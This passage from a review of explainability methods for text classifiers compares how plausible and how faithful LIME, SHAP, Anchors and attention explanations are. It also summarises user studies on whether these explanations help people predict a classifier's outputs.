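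Lu and Ma conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can be complementary and that developers could optimise for both. In their comparison, Shapley values and LIME were the most faithful methods and also shared most of their top words with GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. Their best evidence is that the words GPT-4 chose did better on faithfulness than the gradient and attention methods on newsgroup posts, although GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers.

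This argument is strongest for short texts and for classifiers that remain accurate on reviews from a new source, since their accuracy is less likely to depend on directors' names. It is weaker for long reviews, where there can be several genuine sentiment words and people and the classifier can rely on different ones.

### Do the two scores rise and fall together?

Basu and Chakraborty tested this directly on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people have marked the words that matter. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, they took the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest. They measured these tokens' overlap with the human rationale (IoU) and their win rate against random tokens, then compared the two.

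Across three language models (GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral), the correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, where 0 means no linear relation. Each correlation was based on 351 to 493 sentence pairs. How well an explanation matched people's markings therefore barely predicted whether it beat random words.

Basu and Chakraborty estimate that they had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so they can't rule out a smaller one. But a correlation of 0.14 would account for only 2% of the variation in either score, so a strong relation is unlikely for these models on this task.

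But GPT-2 is a poor test case. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was 31% to 34% across the prompts Basu and Chakraborty tried, about the same as guessing among three answers. A model that is guessing probably wouldn't rely on the words people mark. The win rate is also an uncertain measure. For another model, Llama 3.2, attention's win rate on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6% when they replaced words instead of deleting them. The two methods gave win rates within 5 points of each other for the three models in the correlation test, but any random error in the scores would still push the correlation towards 0.

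These results don't refute Lu and Ma, who asked whether the methods that are more faithful on average are also more plausible on average. Basu and Chakraborty asked whether, for one method and one model, the more plausible explanations are also the more faithful ones. The answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second. The task differs too. In e-SNLI, the evidence often lies in the relation between two words, such as "sits" and "laying", whereas a single word can determine the sentiment of a short review. The same calculation for LIME, SHAP and Anchors on film reviews would be more informative here.

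*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relation across classifiers between plausibility and "circuit retention", a measure based on the network's internal parts. RoBERTa models had some of the most plausible explanations but often scored poorly on circuit retention, while several BERT models showed the reverse. This is only indirect evidence about sentiment explanations, because the task is different and the measure doesn't test whether a list of words drove a prediction.

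### Training classifiers on human rationales

If a classifier relies on different words than people do, a developer can try to change the classifier. Kamp and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a model's attention differed from the human rationale. Depending on the model, this improved the average F1 score in 6 to 8 of 14 versions of their tasks. The clearest gain was for BERT at detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, where the F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. They measured how well the models classified texts, but not whether explanations of the models became more plausible or faithful.

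Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured all three. They trained classifiers to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationales}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The first term is the usual error on the labels. The second is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high score for the human-marked words alone and a low score for random words from the same text. Resck and colleagues varied the weights and picked a good compromise by hand for each dataset and model. The table shows how these classifiers differ from ones trained only on labels on the two sentiment datasets, using LIME. Positive numbers are improvements in every column.

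| Texts and classifier | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews, BERT-Mini | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews, logistic regression | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tweets, BERT-Mini | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
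| Tweets, logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Plausibility, measured by AUPRC, rose in all six cases with little or no loss of accuracy, but the gains were small. For DistilBERT on film reviews, AUPRC rose from about 11.4 to 11.9 on a scale of 100. Resck and colleagues also chose the classifiers using results on the test data, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Accuracy can fall more elsewhere, as on hate speech, where a logistic regression gained 7 points of AUPRC but lost over 9 points of accuracy.

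Among the faithfulness scores, sufficiency improved or stayed the same, while comprehensiveness hardly changed or fell slightly. The new training includes texts made only of human-marked words, so the short texts in the keep-only test are more familiar to the classifier, and it may simply handle them better. The improvement in sufficiency therefore doesn't necessarily mean that LIME described these classifiers more accurately.

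Resck and colleagues also respond to the objection, from Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution, that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem. They point out that they change what the classifier relies on and never adjust LIME or SHAP to please people. This is a fair reply provided that the explanations stay faithful. It wouldn't cover a method like Mihaila's, which learned from human rationales which words to display while the classifier stayed the same. If that classifier relied on Spielberg's name, it would still do so even though the explanation had become more convincing.

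## Do these explanations help people predict what the classifier will do?

There is little evidence that these explanations help people predict the classifier's output, at least for film reviews. The usual test is forward simulation, in which people predict the output on new texts, with and without explanations. For example, a reader who learns from one explanation that Spielberg's name pushes the output towards positive should expect a positive label for the next review that names him, even if the reviewer hated the film.

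Forward simulation measures whether people have learned how the classifier behaves, which plausibility and faithfulness don't cover. An explanation that lists "Spielberg" may be faithful but useless for predicting the classifier's output on the next twenty reviews if none of them mentions him. An unfaithful explanation can also help. If reviews that name Spielberg usually contain "blockbuster", a reader who wrongly believes that "blockbuster" matters to the classifier will still make good predictions. A plausible explanation may teach a reader nothing if it lists a word such as "moving", which she would have guessed anyway.

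### How to stop people from guessing

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed showing people a text with its explanation and asking them to predict the classifier's output. Hong and Roth (2026) still define forward simulation this way in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. But the explanation can reveal the output: LIME's weights add up to a predicted probability, so people can find the label by adding them.

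Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people explanations for one set of texts and tested how well they could predict the classifier's output on another. They also tested people after showing them the same examples without explanations, since people can learn from examples alone. They required an answer for every text, so that a method couldn't do well by helping with only a few easy cases.

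Hase and Bansal's most important control was to choose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Their film-review classifier was right 81% of the time, so without this control, someone who labelled every review correctly but knew nothing about the classifier would predict its output 81% of the time. With the control, that person would score 50%.

In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, people saw a text, the classifier's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicted the output for an edited version of the text.

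### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with excerpts from film reviews, and others with census records that a classifier used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten students returned for a second round with different data and another method. The study included 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

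In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new ones. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new ones again. Before they saw explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table combines the forward and counterfactual tests.

| Data | Method | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Average rating (1 to 7) |
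|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 | 4.78 |
| Film reviews | Anchors | +1.7 | −7.7 to 11.1 | 3.86 |
| Income records | LIME | +11.3 | 2.4 to 20.1 | 5.36 |
| Income records | Anchors | +5.0 | −3.6 to 13.6 | 4.99 |

Only LIME on income records had a clear effect. This result needs some caution because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods worked, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong among the ten tests. In the forward test alone, with both kinds of data combined, LIME's gain was 5.7 points (−3.4 to 14.8) and Anchors' was 0.9 (−9.6 to 11.3).

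The intervals for film reviews are wide enough to include both a useful gain of 10 points and a loss nearly as large. Each is based on fewer than 200 responses, and narrowing them to plus or minus 3 points would take roughly ten times as many. Any benefit from LIME or Anchors for sentiment was therefore too small for this study to detect, but that doesn't show they are useless.

LIME may have done better on income records because every record has the same fields. If marital status matters for one person, it probably matters for the next, whereas a word from one review may never occur in another. The students also couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

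One counterfactual item shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict the label. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", was labelled negative. The anchor was {bittersweet}, so it no longer applied after the edit. LIME listed five words, including the three that had changed, but each had a weight below 0.04 while the intercept was 0.91, which gave readers little reason to expect a different label. Across the explanation methods, people answered correctly only 7 times out of 13 after seeing an explanation.

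### Ratings and results

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods, although its estimated benefit was smaller than Anchors'.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people were more accurate on the counterfactual items whose explanations they had rated highly. Across 640 film-review responses, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. They found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, but they note that this doesn't prove there is no link. Their caution is fair, because the range includes a gain of about 5 points per rating step, which would still be useful.

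### The study behind Anchors

The 2018 paper that introduced Anchors reports a much better result. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted the outputs of three models, none of which analyzed sentiment: one predicted income, one predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and one answered questions about two images.

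Students could answer "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues told them to make a prediction only if they were very confident. The table shows the percentage of questions on which they made a prediction and the percentage of those predictions that were right.

| Task | Explanations seen | Right: LIME | Right: Anchors | Answered: LIME | Answered: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | one | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
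| Income | two | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Rearrest | one | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | two | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
| First image | one | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second image | one | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

People using anchors were rarely wrong when they answered, and they answered faster in all six cases. People using LIME were often confidently wrong, and on the first image they did worse than people without explanations, who got 61.5% of their answers right.

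However, people with anchors left most questions unanswered in five of the six cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all questions answered correctly, which was higher with LIME in every row (about 61% against 43% in the first). This comparison unfairly favors LIME, because people who answer more questions will get more right by luck. If people had instead guessed at random whenever they said they didn't know, each method would have had more right answers in two of the four comparisons on the income and rearrest tasks, which have two possible labels.

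So the study supports the claim that anchors help people know when they can predict the model, which is narrower than the claim that anchors help people predict it. This is valuable if a person can pass difficult cases to someone else. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, which removed this advantage and may be one reason they found so little benefit.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME. But Hase and Bansal's students rated LIME higher, so preferences also seem to depend on the task and how the software presents the explanations.

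### Random words did no worse

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) split 30 crowdworkers into three groups and showed each person 60 IMDB film reviews. Forty came with highlighted words, and the workers had to predict a BERT classifier's output on the other 20. One group saw words chosen by LIME, another saw words chosen by the classifier's attention weights, and the third saw random words. The classifier was wrong on half of the reviews.

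The workers were right 68.0% of the time with LIME, 69.0% with attention and 75.0% with random words. None of the differences is significant (p = 0.35 for LIME against random), so the results don't show that random words are better. But if LIME's words had taught people much about this classifier, the LIME group would probably have done better than the others. The study had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether random words helped, hurt or made no difference. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a study of image classifiers, people predicted worse after seeing uninformative highlighting than after seeing none.

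Pruthi and colleagues also ran the removal and keep-only tests, and LIME came first of seven methods on both. Its comprehensiveness (higher is better) was 0.32, compared with 0.04 for random words, and its sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.06, compared with 0.29. LIME's words mattered much more to the classifier than random ones, but they did not measurably help people predict what the classifier would do.

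People may be slow learners, so Pruthi and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate the classifier, with and without explanations. A BERT "student" trained on 1,000 reviews matched the classifier 91.5% of the time without explanations. When training also pushed the student's attention towards the words LIME highlighted, it matched 91.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% for words chosen by attention. A simpler recurrent network trained on 4,000 reviews improved from 71.1% to 77.1% with LIME, but random words raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain came from the extra training task rather than LIME's choice of words.

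LIME could have performed better than it did in these experiments. Pruthi and colleagues ran it with only twice as many altered copies of each review as the review had tokens (600 for a 300-token review), and with so few copies the weights are noisy.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Of these user studies, only the one by Schoenegger and colleagues compares LIME, SHAP and Anchors. They explained detectors that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and chose this task because people have few intuitions about it. Hardly anyone knows which words suggest ChatGPT, whereas most readers know that "tedious" suggests a bad review.

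The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one method and one of three detectors. The procedure followed Hase and Bansal's forward test, except that each test text was paired with a training text that had a similar explanation, so that people could apply what they had learned. The last column shows their average agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that the explanation would help them predict what the detector would do.

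| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | "Will help me predict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 0.006 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.551 | 2.84 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 | 2.51 |

People expected LIME's explanations to help them most, but then did almost 10 points worse than before at predicting the detector's decisions. They also rated LIME highest for showing why the detector made a decision and how it worked in general. The changes in performance for SHAP and Anchors were small enough to be due to chance.

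The fall with LIME occurred for all three detectors but wasn't significant for any single one. The p-value of 0.006 may be too low, because the test treats all the predictions as independent even though each person made 18 of them.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may be part of the reason, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word. Instability could be another reason. When they ran LIME five times on the same text, its explanations agreed at only 0.136, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anchors scored 0.160 and SHAP 0.695. Someone who looks for patterns in explanations that change from run to run may well find false ones.

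### Removal and pointing tests on the detectors

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the words chosen by the explanations had driven the detectors' predictions. They masked up to ten words and measured how far accuracy fell on texts the detector had classified correctly, and how far it rose on texts it had misclassified. In a "pointing game", they combined random sentences by people and by ChatGPT into mixed texts. An explanation scored a hit if its top word came from a sentence of the type the detector had predicted. For Anchors, they used the share of the anchor's words that came from such sentences.

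| Words chosen by | Fall, right predictions (%) | Rise, wrong predictions (%) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2 | 75.1 | 0.565 |
| SHAP | 50.4 | 62.3 | 0.692 |
| LIME | 46.9 | 57.3 | 0.546 |
| Anchors | 28.3 | 100.0 | 0.589 |

For correct predictions, no method beat random masking, and Anchors was far behind. Its perfect score on wrong predictions is based on only 105 texts, compared with 810.

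Schoenegger and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect Anchors to score best on this test, because it looks for words that are enough to secure the prediction, not the words that affect it most. Anchors probably did badly on comprehensiveness for film reviews for the same reason. Schoenegger and colleagues still expect masking an anchor to change more predictions than masking random words, but when the classifier was right, it changed fewer. Short anchors leave fewer words to mask, and these anchors were also weaker than usual because the team lowered the precision threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 to save time.

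Removing words may also be a poor test for detectors. Missing words could be a sign of who wrote a text, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words at random made texts look more human to the detectors. If almost any damage changes the label, random masking will be hard to beat. SHAP's clear lead in the pointing game, which leaves the sentences intact, suggests that its explanations contained information about the detectors. Yet people who saw them improved by only 2.3 points, which isn't significant.

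### Newer studies and simulated users

Recent user studies are larger, but they don't settle the question for sentiment. *CoAX* (2026) tested 335 people on forward simulation with two kinds of explanation or none, after excluding another 165 who failed what it calls a straightforward comprehension check. If a third of recruits don't understand the display, an average over all users will probably underestimate how much explanations can help the rest.

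*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a model's labels for beer reviews and news articles, but showed them the explanation for each text they were judging. The models were also right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so participants could score that high by labelling the texts correctly and ignoring the explanations. Hase and Bansal had designed their study to avoid both problems.

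Some researchers now replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper and avoid the problem of fatigue. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the outputs of classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and other datasets, using LIME for the word-based explanations. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three models but worsened those of the fourth, a Llama model.

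The simulated users mostly seemed to solve the task themselves. On IMDB, their answers matched the true label nearly 100% of the time, with or without explanations, although the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Hiding the label names prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then help just by revealing what the hidden labels mean. One that only named the predicted class beat every concept-based method Poché and colleagues tried. The simulated users were models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might follow the explanations better.

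People can make the same mistake as these models if they rely on their own judgement of each review, which is a poor guide to when the classifier will be wrong.

### What this means for plausibility and faithfulness

Neither faithfulness scores nor users' ratings can replace a test of how well people predict the classifier. LIME had the best faithfulness scores in Pruthi and colleagues' comparison but did not measurably help people. Hase and Bansal found no link between ratings of explanations and accuracy in predicting the classifier, and Schoenegger and colleagues' participants gave their highest ratings to the method that misled them.

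The results weaken the case for plausibility more than the case for faithfulness. A faithful explanation can still help a developer find a fault, as in the newsgroup example, even if it doesn't help anyone predict how the classifier will label the next review. Plausibility is supposed to benefit the reader, but these studies give no sign that explanations people find convincing teach them how a classifier behaves. Faithfulness is therefore the better score to use if one has to choose between them.

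However, ratings are different from agreement with human rationales, which none of the four main user studies measured. So it is unknown whether Anchors' close match with human rationales in the 2022 study would help people predict what a sentiment classifier will do. The nearest evidence is Hase and Bansal's estimate of 1.7 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

A better experiment would deliberately vary the quality of the explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this design for charts of values over time. Participants learn to predict a classifier's output from highlighted regions that overlap the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. For sentiment, one could train a classifier to rely on a known shortcut, such as Spielberg's name. One group would see explanations that list the name, and another would see explanations that list only "moving". Both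 groups would then predict the classifier's output on negative reviews of Spielberg's films.
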